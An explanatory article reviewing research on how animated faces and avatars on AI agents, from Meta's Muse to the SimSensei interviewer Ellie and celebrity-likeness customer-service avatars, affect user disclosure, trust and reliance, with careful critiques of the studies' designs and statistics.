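# How animated faces and embodied avatars change user trust, disclosure and reliance on AI

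## What embodied agents are, and what trust, disclosure and reliance mean

An embodied agent is a conversational AI that appears as an animated face or body, on a screen or in virtual reality. It speaks aloud and moves its lips in time with the words, and most also shift their gaze, change expression and gesture. Companies and universities have built embodied agents as tutors, sales assistants, clinical interviewers and companions. Since the 1990s researchers have studied whether people tell an AI more, believe it more, follow its advice more often or grow fonder of it when it has a face or body. They still disagree, partly because these are four different effects and a study of one is easily mistaken for a study of another.

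Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, is a current example. It launched on 8 September 2026 as a chat program. Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), described an interface much like a text thread, in which users could name their agent and make an avatar for it. Two months later, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced live voice and moving, speaking "expressive avatars" for the Muse app, initially only in the United States. Users can choose from hundreds of voices and can use voice alone, show the avatar beside the conversation, or show it full screen. The avatar also reacts while the user is still talking, which Meta says is "so you can tell it's following along".

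The default figure is a cartoon character called Jolly, which users can swap for a person, an animal or something else. An embodied agent that looks and behaves like a person is usually called a virtual human, so Jolly is an embodied agent but not a virtual human. "Avatar" means only the visible figure, whether software or a person controls it. Text-only and voice-only agents are the same kind of AI without a figure, and they matter here mostly as comparisons.

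Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that works across a person's everyday apps from a dedicated computer with its own browser, with as much access as that person grants. Someone who trusts such an agent too much can be harmed by what it does as well as by what it says.

### How a real-time avatar works

The simplest design is a chain of separate programs, each passing its output to the next. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) built one to run Alex, a virtual-reality character sitting in a café, whom participants were to treat as a childhood friend visiting from Berkeley. When the participant stopped talking, speech-recognition software turned the recording into text. A language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote a reply, and a small script removed emojis and formatting marks. Speech-synthesis software then turned the reply into sound, and Alex's body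 moved through a speaking animation while the sound played. The round trip took about two seconds.

A two-second delay that users accept in a text chat is long in spoken conversation. English speakers leave an average of about 239 milliseconds between turns, according to earlier research cited by Arora and colleagues, and listeners interpret a longer silence as hesitation or confusion. An animated face makes the silence worse because the user can see that the face isn't reacting.

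Engineers shorten the wait by overlapping the stages. The language model produces its reply a few words at a time, so the synthesiser can start speaking before the sentence is complete. Lip movement is harder to overlap because lip shapes depend on the sounds coming next as well as the present one (people round their lips for the "oo" in "soon" while still on the "s"). The animation software would therefore work best if it could look ahead in finished audio, but waiting for that audio would bring the delay back. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), speech synthesis should take no more than 100 to 200 milliseconds to deliver its first sound, and the face has to fit into the same time. Among commercial face generators, the reported median delay is 180 milliseconds for Anam's CARA-3 and about 600 for Tavus's Phoenix-4.

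A talking avatar has to move more than its lips to look natural. Meta's developer post *Foster Meaningful Connections and Interactions with Audio To Expression* attributes the robotic look of many talking avatars to headsets that can animate only the mouth, and presents software that infers facial movement from the sound of speech. The avatar's gaze also has to be well timed. People look away when they are thinking and want to keep their turn, and Arora and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Andrist and colleagues in which users perceived a virtual agent as thinking if it looked away at the right moments during a pause.

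There are two main ways to animate an avatar. One is to use software to move the joints of a three-dimensional puppet, as with Alex. The other, used in newer systems, is to generate the video frame by frame. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, Vidu S1, which starts from a user-uploaded image of a real person, a pet or an anime character and produces up to 42 frames a second on a consumer graphics card. In a 2026 talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Building a real-time visual layer for voice agents* (2026), Sidney Primas, a founder of the avatar company LemonSlice, explained that the generator must take the avatar's expression from the audio. It must also be causal, meaning that it draws each frame from what has already happened, since the rest of the sentence does not exist yet. The picture must stay stable through a long call, and another layer of software has to keep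 everything synchronised.

Muse combines some of these stages. According to Meta's technical figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026), one model generates both what Muse will say and how it will say it, and a second model uses the same stream to produce expressions, lip shapes and gestures. The video is vertical, at 448 by 768 pixels and 25 frames a second. The first sound and picture arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops talking, which is less than half of Alex's delay but more than three times the usual gap between speakers in human conversation.

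Designers can also disguise whatever wait remains. Arora and colleagues had 18 people talk to Alex under four conditions: Alex sat idle while the reply was on its way, or a loading spinner appeared overhead, or Alex said something like "hmm", or Alex tapped the table or folded his arms and looked around. The gestures made Alex seem more lifelike and more present than the spinner did, and the spinner made the character seem less human. The sample was small and young, and 11 of the 18 had hardly used virtual reality before, so the size of the effect is anyone's guess. The direction is plausible. What bothers me less than it might a usability expert is

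 the missing progress bar. The finger-tapping is another matter: it depicts a person thinking, and the software plays it during every wait, whatever the language model is doing.

Nods raise the same difficulty. A listener's nod or "mhm", which linguists call a backchannel, normally shows the speaker that the listener has understood so far. In a chain like Alex's, the language model receives the words only after the speaker has finished, so a nod halfway through a sentence could not be based on the model's processing of that sentence.

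### From scripted characters to language models

The embodied agents of the 1990s ran on hand-written rules. At the MIT Media Lab, Justine Cassell's group built Rea, a life-sized estate agent on a projection screen, which followed visitors with cameras and answered with speech, gaze and gesture. Jeff Rickel and Lewis Johnson at the University of Southern California built Steve, which taught trainees to run a ship's machinery in virtual reality. Neither agent could discuss much outside its subject. Most office workers encountered a cruder agent, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office 97.

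Researchers who wanted a freer conversation often used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a system that seems automatic. This let them study how people respond to a capable agent years before anyone could build one. Clinical interviewing systems followed in the 2010s, and in the 2020s language models made scripts unnecessary. An agent can now talk about whatever the user brings up, and software like Vidu S1 can give it almost any face. Much of the older evidence, however, comes from agents whose words an experimenter chose in advance. Those experiments are well controlled, but people may respond differently to an agent that can answer anything.

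### Four effects that can come apart

On the day Muse's voice feature came out, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that he had "a sticky situation" and had asked his Muse for advice. He called it "sage and calm as always". *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (Gangwar, 2026) reproduces the post, which is a useful example even though it is an advertisement.

Disclosure is what users reveal about themselves, as Wang did when he told Muse about his situation. Researchers measure it in at least three ways: how willing people say they are to talk, how much they say, and whether they admit to sensitive facts. These measures can differ, because a person can talk for an hour without admitting anything sensitive. One reason people hold back is impression management, which means shaping their answers to be seen favourably.

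"Sage" expresses trust, the user's attitude that the system is able, honest and well-meaning. These three parts come from research on human organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who proposed in 1995 that people judge one another's ability, integrity and benevolence separately. A user might therefore think an agent means well but isn't very capable.

Wang's readers cannot know whether he then followed Muse's advice. Following it would be reliance, which means acting on what the system says. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right.

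Attachment is an emotional bond with the agent. Attached users seek the agent out and are distressed at losing it. Attachment differs from rapport, the felt ease of a conversation, which can fade within a day. It also differs from social presence, the feeling of being with someone rather than using a device. Social presence is often the first thing a face changes, and many theories of embodied agents hold that a face's other effects depend on it. But a user can feel strong social presence without believing what the agent says.

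Suppose a woman uses Muse to rehearse for a job interview, one of the uses Meta suggests, every evening for a week. She tells the agent that her last employer dismissed her, which she has not told her friends. She enjoys the sessions and would miss them. The agent advises her to raise the dismissal at the start of the interview, but she decides against it because she doubts the agent's knowledge of her line of work. Her disclosure is high, she has some attachment and her trust is mixed, but she does not rely on the agent for the one decision that matters. Her brother relies on his satnav at every junction even though its voice irritates him.

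Trust in a system is warranted when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is and how good the intentions behind it are. John Lee and Katrina See similarly argued in 2004 that designers of automation should aim for trust that matches a machine's capabilities, rather than for as much trust as possible. A friendly face fails this test if it raises people's confidence in good and bad advisers equally, because the extra confidence doesn't help them tell which kind they have. Intentions need checking too, because an accurate agent that steers its users towards its owner's products deserves less trust than its accuracy suggests.

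### What a fair test of the face requires

Suppose Meta found that people who use Muse full screen take its suggestions more often than people who type to it. The cause might be the face, the voice, which the typists never heard, or the wording, if spoken replies are shorter than written ones. Users also choose the display themselves, so those who go full screen may already have liked Muse.

To isolate the effect of the face, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to either the embodied agent or a voice-only agent that speaks the same words in the same voice. The two agents should also respond after the same delay. Drawing a face takes time, and if the voice-only agent answers sooner, any harm from the longer wait will look like an effect of the face. A third group with a text-only agent would show what the voice contributes.

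It is hard to keep a language model's wording the same across an experiment, because the same question can produce a different reply each time. Experimenters can script the replies, which works well for a single piece of advice but badly for a long conversation. In a long conversation, the face can also change what is said. If a nod encourages someone to say more, the agent has more to respond to, and within a few turns the two groups are having different conversations. The experimenter can then hold constant only the model, its instructions and the voice. Any difference between the groups is still due to the face, but the face may have caused it by changing the conversation.

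The choice of outcome matters just as much. Ratings are what people say about the agent on a questionnaire, behaviour is what they do, and accuracy is whether they reach the right answer. The participants who met Alex had to learn a few facts about the character's life and rated how lifelike it seemed, but those ratings don't show whether they would have taken its advice.

An invented example shows how trust and reliance can rise while accuracy falls. An agent advises people on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 70 of them. When the agent has only a voice, people follow its advice on 60 of the 70 questions it gets right and 20 of the 30 it gets wrong. They also answer correctly on the 10 questions where they reject its wrong advice, so they get 70 right in total. When the agent also has a face, people rate it as more trustworthy and follow its advice on 67 of the 70 and 29 of the 30.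 Reliance rises from 80 questions to 96, but correct answers fall from 70 to 68. A researcher who measured only trust ratings, or only how often people followed the advice, would conclude that the face had helped.

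## The case that virtual interviewers help people speak honestly

In the early 2010s, a group at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies built a virtual human to interview people about depression and trauma. The group included Jonathan Gratch, Albert Rizzo, Louis-Philippe Morency and the social psychologist Gale Lucas. They argue that a virtual interviewer can draw more honest answers to sensitive questions than a human interviewer or a questionnaire can. If they are right, an embodied agent could help doctors find illnesses that patients now hide.

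Gratch, Lucas and colleagues set out the reasoning in *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper. Fear of what the doctor will think and the wish to make a good impression keep patients from answering fully. Doctors build rapport to make patients more open, and it helps, but the doctor is still the person whose opinion the patient fears. A questionnaire removes both the doctor and the rapport. A virtual human can nod, sympathise and ask follow-up questions with nobody listening, so in principle a patient could have both rapport and anonymity.

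The group distinguishes two ways another person can inhibit an answer. "Mere presence" is the effect of having someone else in the room. "Mere belief" is the effect of thinking that someone, wherever they are, is taking in and judging the answers at that moment. Survey researchers had already found a way to separate the two effects. An interviewer reads out a question, for example about drug use, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. The interviewer is still in the room but doesn't learn the answer, and people respond more honestly.

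| Format | Another person in the room | Belief that someone is judging the answers now | Rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interviewer present, answers in a sealed envelope | Yes | No | Some |
| Form filled in alone | No | No | Little or none |
| Virtual human with a supposed human operator | No | Yes | Some |
| Virtual human that supposedly runs by itself | No | No | Some |

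### What computer forms had already achieved

People confided in computers long before computers had faces. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared a computer form with a paper form or a face-to-face interview. People disclosed more to the computer by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, a fairly small effect that fell to 0.21 without six outlying studies. The difference was much larger when the computer was compared with face-to-face interviews (0.62) than with paper forms (0.20). It was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for other questions (0.16), and among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults.

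The advantage was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and much smaller, though still present, in those from 1992 to 1994. Perhaps people had learned what computers could do with their answers, or computer forms had come to look more like paper ones. But Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled 460 effect sizes from surveys covering 125,672 people and found that respondents still reported more sensitive behaviour on a computer than on paper.

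Given these figures, the relevant comparison for a virtual human is the anonymous form. People could easily answer a virtual human more honestly than a human interviewer simply because it isn't human, even if its face and nods contribute nothing. To show that rapport adds something, a virtual human has to get more honest answers than a form that people fill in alone. Gratch and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that nobody had directly compared a rapport-building virtual human with an ordinary computer form.

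### How SimSensei conducts an interview

The group's system, SimSensei, has an on-screen interviewer, a woman named Ellie. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team developed it. They first recorded 120 face-to-face interviews and studied what the interviewers did. Next, two hidden operators ran Ellie for 140 participants, one controlling her words and the other her nods and expressions, because a single person couldn't manage both. The team then automated Ellie and tested the result on another 91 people.

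An automated interview lasts 15 to 25 minutes and starts with easy questions to build rapport, such as where the person is from. Ellie then asks about symptoms ("How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?") and ends with questions meant to restore a better mood, such as what the person is most proud of.

Ellie has about 100 fixed utterances, 60 of them main questions, and simple rules determine what she says between those questions. In an example from DeVault and colleagues, Ellie asked a participant how things had been lately, and the participant replied "Not good at all". Because the answer took less than four seconds, the software played a prompt asking for more. The participant then talked about getting out of prison and feeling that life was not where it should be, and Ellie said she was sorry. The software chose that response because the participant's words had a negative average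 score in a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative, so it did not have to interpret what leaving prison might mean to someone.

The software times Ellie's nods and smiles in much the same way, using cameras and a microphone to pick up the participant's face, head movements and tone of voice. The human operators could also make her look concerned or say "wow!". The developers left both out of the automated version because the software couldn't determine when either was appropriate, and they judged a missing reaction to be less risky than a wrong one.

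Participants seem to have been fairly comfortable talking to Ellie, the virtual interviewer. Nearly 88 percent of those who met the automated version agreed that they were willing to share information with her, although only 27.5 percent thought she could sense their body language. On a standard rapport questionnaire, the automated Ellie scored 75.4, the human interviewers scored 74.4, and Ellie run by hidden operators scored 80.7. These scores came from three separate groups at successive stages of the project, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to a type of interviewer, so I would not read much into a difference of a few points.

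An earlier experiment, reported in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007), tested whether the timing of the nods matters. People watched a training video about sexual harassment and retold it to an animated listener. For some speakers, the listener nodded and shifted posture in response to their voice and movements. For others, the software replayed the listener's movements from a previous speaker's session, so the nods were just as frequent but came at arbitrary moments.

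Later papers from the group cite work of this kind as evidence that well-timed backchannels increase feelings of rapport. The 2007 results support a narrower claim, that good timing apparently made people more fluent, which is useful in an interview. In 12 matched pairs, speakers facing the badly timed listener used about twice as many fillers such as "um" (15.8 against 8.0) and stumbled about twice as often. But the two full groups, of 24 speakers each, gave their listeners similar rapport ratings, 5.0 with good timing and 4.8 without, on a scale from 0 to 8. Speakers in the matched pairs also said more to the badly timed listener (459 words against 299), so measuring disclosure by word count would have wrongly favored that listener.

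Timing may matter most to socially anxious people. In *Does the Contingency of Agents’ Nonverbal Feedback Affect Users’ Social Anxiety?*, a further analysis of the same experiment, Kang, Gratch and colleagues (2008) found that speakers with more social anxiety felt less rapport and more embarrassment when the nods came at the wrong moments.

Some of the better evidence on what people actually reveal also comes from socially anxious people. Kang and Gratch (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure*, had 108 people answer ten personal questions, including one about their most common sexual fantasy, asked by someone presented as a potential flatmate. The flatmate appeared on ordinary video, on video filtered to show only outlines, or as a virtual human. Coders counted the disclosures in the transcripts and rated how intimate they were. Socially anxious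 participants revealed more, and more intimate, information to the virtual human than to the person on ordinary video. Less anxious participants showed no such difference.

The experimenters told everyone who met the virtual human that another participant was controlling it, so these people's openness can't be explained by a belief that nobody was there. They were also told that the other participant would see them as an avatar. They may have opened up because they were hidden, in which case the interviewer's face had little effect.

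### The 2014 belief experiment

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of merely believing that a person is listening. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, and each talked to Ellie with nobody else in the room. The experimenters told some participants that Ellie was an automated system and others that she was "like a puppet", with a colleague in another room who would see and hear them and choose her responses. Independently of what participants were told, either hidden operators or software actually ran the interview. Some participants were therefore wrong about whether a person was listening.

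The researchers started with 239 people but dropped 21 sessions in which the operators had found out what the participant believed. They also dropped everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards whether a computer or a human had controlled Ellie. That left 154 participants, 77 who believed a computer controlled her and 77 who believed a human did. The system had failed in nine of those sessions, so most of the tests used 145 people. The test of fear used 134 because 11 had not completed the questionnaire.

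Participants who believed Ellie was automated reported less fear of being judged during the interview than those who believed an operator controlled her, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6 (p = 0.03). The paper reports an effect of 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.39, as do the group averages and their standard errors. The first group also scored lower on impression management (56.3 against 59.8), an effect of 0.37 that only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). The questionnaire measured impression management indirectly, through agreement with flattering statements that are unlikely to be wholly true.

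Whether human operators or software actually ran Ellie made no detectable difference to either measure. Participants did find the system more usable with the operators (73.9) than with the software (67.2). The automated Ellie made more mistakes, and participants noticed, but they were no more afraid of her judgement.

A longer article followed in *Computers in Human Behavior*. It almost certainly covered the same participants, since the university's account of it, Abrams (2014), *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, gives the same number of recruits and quotes some of the same remarks. The journal article added two outcomes that did not rely on self-report. People who believed Ellie was automated showed more intense sadness on their faces, according to an analysis of the video, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

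Those additions matter because the questionnaire results are hard to interpret. On the fear scale, for instance, people reported whether they had been afraid of the interviewer noticing their shortcomings. Someone who thinks the interviewer is a computer program has an obvious reason to say no, whatever they revealed to it. Gratch and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked an objective measure of disclosure. Facial expressions of sadness are harder to explain away, but they are not the same as admitting to a symptom.

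The exclusions are a bigger worry. If 21 of the 85 people excluded from the main analysis were dropped because of the operators, the other 64, more than a quarter of everyone recruited, were dropped because they gave the wrong answer about who controlled Ellie. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but people who see through a cover story may differ from people who accept it, and the two cover stories may have failed with different kinds of people.

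Abrams's article opens with the claim that patients disclose more willingly to virtual humans than to "actual ones". The experiment did not test that, since every participant talked to a virtual human. It varied whether participants thought a stranger was watching from the next room, and being watched by a hidden stranger may well be more unpleasant than talking to a doctor. One participant complained, "I don't even know these people." Ellie's face was also the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether a face helped.

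Research from outside the group gives some support to the narrower finding that beliefs about the interviewer change how people behave. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, ran online interviews for a mock job and told participants that the interviewer was either a human or a computer. The label alone changed how participants responded, but not their impressions of the interviewer or the emotions they reported.

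Believing that no person is listening can help people speak honestly even when the belief is false. A hidden operator was listening to some of the participants who felt safest with Ellie, and researchers later studied the recordings. In 1996, Weisband and Kiesler warned that if an "illusion of privacy" led people to let down their guard, companies as well as doctors would have a cheap way of getting sensitive information out of them.

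### Service members and the health form

A 2017 study directly compared a virtual interviewer with a form, the official health assessment that American service members complete when they return from deployment. The assessment goes on their military record, and many hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder because of the stigma, or because they fear losing a posting or a security clearance. In earlier research on the assessment, soldiers who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed.

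Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Technical failures reduced the sample to 24. Each participant answered questions about three core symptoms (intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, and being constantly on edge) on the official form, on an anonymised computer version, and in an interview with the virtual human. Two coders classified the spoken replies as yes or no and agreed on every answer.

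The service members reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymised form and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. The totals for all 24 people were about 6, 8 and 19 symptoms. They reported significantly more symptoms to the interviewer than on the official form (p = 0.01) or the anonymised one (p = 0.04), while the two forms did not differ significantly (p = 0.66). Lucas and colleagues conclude that rapport encourages disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity.

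With 24 people, a handful of answers could have changed the result. The questions also differed. The question on the form was whether people had been "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled" because of a frightening, horrible or upsetting experience. The virtual interviewer asked about any recent times when they had felt "jumpy or easily startled". That question is easier to say yes to. For example, a soldier who has jumped at a slammed door could truthfully say yes to it after answering no on the form.

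In a second study, of 132 service members and veterans, Lucas and colleagues used the virtual interviewer's exact questions on the anonymised form. The gap was smaller than in the first study. The 126 people who completed both reported an average of 1.21 symptoms in the interview and 1.05 on the form, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The difference between the number of symptoms people reported to the virtual interviewer and on the form was much clearer among those with milder symptoms. Participants had also completed a longer PTSD checklist. Those who scored below the median on it reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the virtual interviewer and 0.17 on the form (p < 0.001), while those above it reported almost the same number each way (1.92 and 1.95). When Lucas and colleagues adjusted for checklist scores across the whole sample, the overall difference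 became significant (p = 0.02). They suggest that a virtual interviewer could detect people whom questionnaires miss.

Regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern. Some people with low checklist scores will have under-reported on questionnaires that day, and they would tend to report a little more on a different kind of measure afterwards. High scorers would tend to report a little less, which could cancel out a small general increase. Making the prediction about milder symptoms in advance and testing it on a new sample would help to settle the question.

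The order of the tasks is another problem, which the second study did not fix. In both studies, everyone completed the anonymised form before meeting the virtual interviewer, so they had already answered a question about nightmares and had time to remember more before the interviewer raised the subject. Lucas and colleagues point out that some of the National Guard members completed the official form last, which makes order an unlikely explanation for the difference between that form and the interview. They accept that order could have contributed to the difference between the anonymised form and the interview, which is the comparison that the argument about rapport depends on.

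Even with identical wording, the form required a yes or no, while the interviewer invited people to describe their experiences. Open questions might bring out more symptoms even without a face, and Lucas and colleagues propose testing this with open-ended questions on paper. A voice asking the same questions would be another useful comparison. In the virtual interviewer's favour, participants reported at least as much in the interview even though it was arguably less anonymous than the form, since the researchers recorded their faces and voices.

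### Whether the extra symptoms are real

No clinician examined the service members to confirm the additional symptoms. Lucas and colleagues treat higher reporting as more honest reporting, which is reasonable for service members with strong motives to hide symptoms. But a sympathetic interviewer that asks for examples could also lead people to describe ordinary bad dreams and jumpiness, which coders then count as symptoms. Extra reports from people with few other signs of PTSD are consistent with both hidden cases and false alarms. Weisband and Kiesler similarly thought that computer forms might measure something different from their paper originals.

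Rizzo and Shilling (2017), in *Clinical Virtual Reality tools to advance the prevention, assessment, and treatment*, add a little evidence from service members whom SimSensei interviewed before and after a deployment to Afghanistan. The service members' faces showed more sadness and less happiness afterwards. Something had probably changed for them, but facial expressions can't confirm that a particular person has a symptom such as nightmares.

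A better check would compare a virtual interviewer's conclusions with a clinician's diagnosis of the same patients. The SimSensei developers used a weaker measure, questionnaires that participants filled out about themselves before the interview. DeVault and colleagues report that people who scored as depressed varied their head movements less and were less expressive while talking to the operator-run Ellie. This is an average difference between groups, so it doesn't show how many individual cases the system would catch or miss. The comparison would also have counted anyone who hid symptoms on the questionnaire as healthy.

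A clinician's diagnosis would also be an imperfect standard. If patients conceal things from doctors but tell a virtual interviewer the truth, the interviewer's results will sometimes differ from the doctor's diagnosis and be wrongly counted as errors. For drug use, a urine or hair test could show which was right. No comparable test exists for intrusive memories, so researchers would have to follow people over time to see whether those who reported extra symptoms went on to need treatment.

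The advantage may also depend on how sensitive the subject is. *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* compared a virtual agent with real experts and concluded that the agent would be most practical in sex-related health, where anonymity may help patients talk. This fits Weisband and Kiesler's finding that computers have their largest advantage on sensitive questions.

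All of these systems asked questions their designers had written in advance. DeVault and colleagues counted this as a strength because every patient hears the same question in the same tone, so clinicians can compare the answers. An interviewer that runs on a language model can follow up on a detail like the prison sentence that Ellie's word scores missed. It can also phrase a question about nightmares differently for each patient, and the National Guard study suggests how much the phrasing might matter. Its developers would need to test its accuracy separately, even if they kept Ellie's face.

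## The case that faces win trust the system has not earned

When Ellie told a participant that she was sorry, the participant heard sympathy from a woman who seemed to be listening, but the software had only added up word scores. Critics of humanlike interfaces think users make a similar mistake about trust, because a face leads them to credit an embodied agent with competence and goodwill however good or bad the software is.

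The argument starts from two habits that work tolerably well between people. They judge a stranger's character from the face within moments, and they let a good impression of one quality influence their view of the others. People also apply these habits to machines that look or talk like people, so a pleasant face should make an agent seem knowledgeable and well-meaning. But the agent's designers chose that face and could have attached it to an excellent language model or a poor one, so a worse agent with the same face could have won the same trust.

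A lifelike virtual human no longer requires a studio, which weakens one possible defense of avatars, that a polished face is some evidence of quality because only a serious company could afford one. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) took four photorealistic figures from the library of HeyGen, a commercial avatar service, and connected them to one of OpenAI's smaller models to conduct simulated job interviews.

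### Snap judgements and the halo effect

In 2006 the Princeton psychologists Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of strangers for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second, and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness and competence. Judgements made after a tenth of a second agreed closely with those of other people who had looked for as long as they liked, and a longer look mainly made people more confident. This agreement doesn't show that the judgements were accurate, since everyone can be wrong about the same face. With an embodied agent, even a good judge of faces can't use the face to assess the advice, because the two come from separate pieces of software.

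People go from thinking a system looks trustworthy to thinking it knows what it's talking about because of the halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression raise unrelated ratings. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. Officers who admired a soldier's physique also tended to rate his intelligence and character highly, and Thorndike thought the ratings were far too closely correlated to reflect the soldiers' real qualities.

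In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent and acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly liked his looks, mannerisms and accent, while those who saw the cold version found the same features irritating. The students did not think their liking for him had influenced these ratings, and some who saw the cold version believed his accent had made them dislike him. Users' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether a face has swayed them.

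### Whether people still treat computers as people

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, at Stanford University, argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to, a theory called "computers are social actors". They stated it without qualification in a 1996 book: "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media."

Their best-known evidence concerns politeness. A computer taught people some facts, tested them and commented favourably on its own teaching. Some participants then rated its performance on the same machine, and others on a different machine or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, much as a student might when a teacher asks in person how the lesson went. Yet participants said they would never be polite to a computer. Nass and Youngme Moon later called such responses "mindless", meaning that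 a social cue triggers a habit before the person considers what the machine is.

The computer in that experiment had no face and communicated in text. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the study in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. This weakens the inference that, if such limited cues were enough in the 1990s, a talking face should prompt much stronger social responses now.

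Heyselaar suggested that the theory may hold only for emerging technologies that people are not yet used to. Defenders of the theory can accept this limit and still apply the theory to avatars, because an avatar speaks, takes turns and looks back at the user, whereas a desktop computer is a familiar tool with few social cues. Lau and colleagues cite research in which newer, more responsive technologies still provoke strong social responses. Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan had already proposed a different revision in 2020, suggesting that people with long experience of talking devices may develop habits specific to those devices instead of applying the ones they use with other people.

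If people respond socially to avatars because avatars are new, the extra trust should fade as avatars become ordinary. A 20-minute experiment is too short to show whether it will.

Some researchers expect faces to keep their effect. In AI Magazine's *World welcomes digital humans, including virtual influencers*, Mike Seymour, Alan Dennis and their co-authors argue that human minds are "attuned to and react emotionally to facial signals" even when people know the face isn't real. Their colleague Lingyao Yuan made the same point in an Iowa State University profile: "Sometimes you can't help it." Audiences still cry at films after a century of cinema, which supports this view.

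But a user who thanks an avatar may still doubt what it says, so politeness toward an avatar isn't evidence of trust in it. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer consider the theory of Nass and Reeves useful but incomplete. They propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, somewhat as they treat a puppet, and can play along with the character while remembering the machine that produces it. Research on AI influencers, computer-generated personalities who promote products on social media, suggests something similar. According to Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*, consumers assess such a figure as a person and as a technology at the same time.

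Gender stereotypes do affect credibility, though. In a 1997 experiment by Nass and colleagues, people thought a computer tutor with a female voice was more informative about love and relationships than one with a male voice, and thought the male-voiced tutor was more informative about computers. *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026) found that assistants people perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility on stereotypically feminine tasks and the lowest on stereotypically masculine ones. The task made no difference to the credibility of masculine assistants.

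### Hugh Jackman as a customer-service agent

*Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which some customer-service agents were avatars that looked like a celebrity. People judged these agents to be more capable, benevolent and trustworthy than agents that did not look like a celebrity, and engaged with them more, although the underlying service was the same. This held whether an AI or a human controlled the avatar.

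Suppose an avatar of Jackman and an avatar of someone unknown both explain how to return a pair of shoes. Jackman's films don't show that his avatar knows the returns policy, so if customers think it understands the policy better, the halo effect is a natural explanation.

The extra trust might still have some basis. An actor who licenses his likeness has a reputation to lose, so a customer could reasonably infer that the company behind the avatar is at least not a fraud. But that inference depends on the actor's consent, and the same software can copy his likeness without it.

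An earlier conference paper from the project, *Celebrity at Your Service* (2023), shows that willingness to use an agent does not always rise with trust in it. Users who perceived the agent as more of a celebrity also rated its ability, benevolence and integrity more highly and were more willing to use the service. But AI control made people more willing to use the agent even though they considered it less benevolent, perhaps because they did not need benevolence from a shop assistant.

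Higher trust could be harmless, or even helpful, if people trusted the unknown agent too little to begin with. How they react to errors matters more, because customers can't inspect the software and learn about its quality largely from its mistakes. Yuan and colleagues found that people reacted less negatively to errors when the agent looked like a celebrity. The famous face therefore seems to have raised trust and also made that trust less sensitive to evidence.

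The setting may have made forgiveness easy. *IU Kelley professors study possibilities of AI technology* (Indiana Daily Student, 2023) reports that the team recruited participants through online panels and among Indiana University students, and that in one study participants watched a video of a digital celebrity making a mistake. The viewers lost nothing from the mistake, and a customer who has just lost a refund might be less forgiving.

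There is also evidence that errors can reduce trust more when an agent has a face. *Trust Me If You Can* (Mücksch, Papen and colleagues, 2026) compared a virtual human with a point-and-click interface in an online experiment. When there were no errors, people trusted the virtual human more than the interface, but errors reduced trust in the virtual human more. Mücksch and colleagues suggest that people treat building trust as a social process, and that the virtual human had failed at it.

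The two findings are compatible because Yuan and colleagues compared a famous face with an unknown one, while Mücksch and colleagues compared a virtual human with no virtual human. A humanlike agent may raise expectations that errors then disappoint, and fame may create enough goodwill to soften the disappointment. A sharp fall in trust after an error is also partly good for users, because it means they are noticing how the agent performs. The finding by Mücksch and colleagues is a problem for companies that use virtual humans, but it weakens the claim that a face stops people noticing bad service.

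Dennis's team has since moved from shops to public health. The University of Warwick's *Remaking Public Service* describes an experiment that Dennis presented at a seminar there. Either a digital Jackman or an unknown virtual human delivered a message about skin cancer. People trusted the message more when it came from Jackman's likeness, and also when they could interact with the agent. Those with more trust also intended more strongly to follow the advice, such as getting a skin check.

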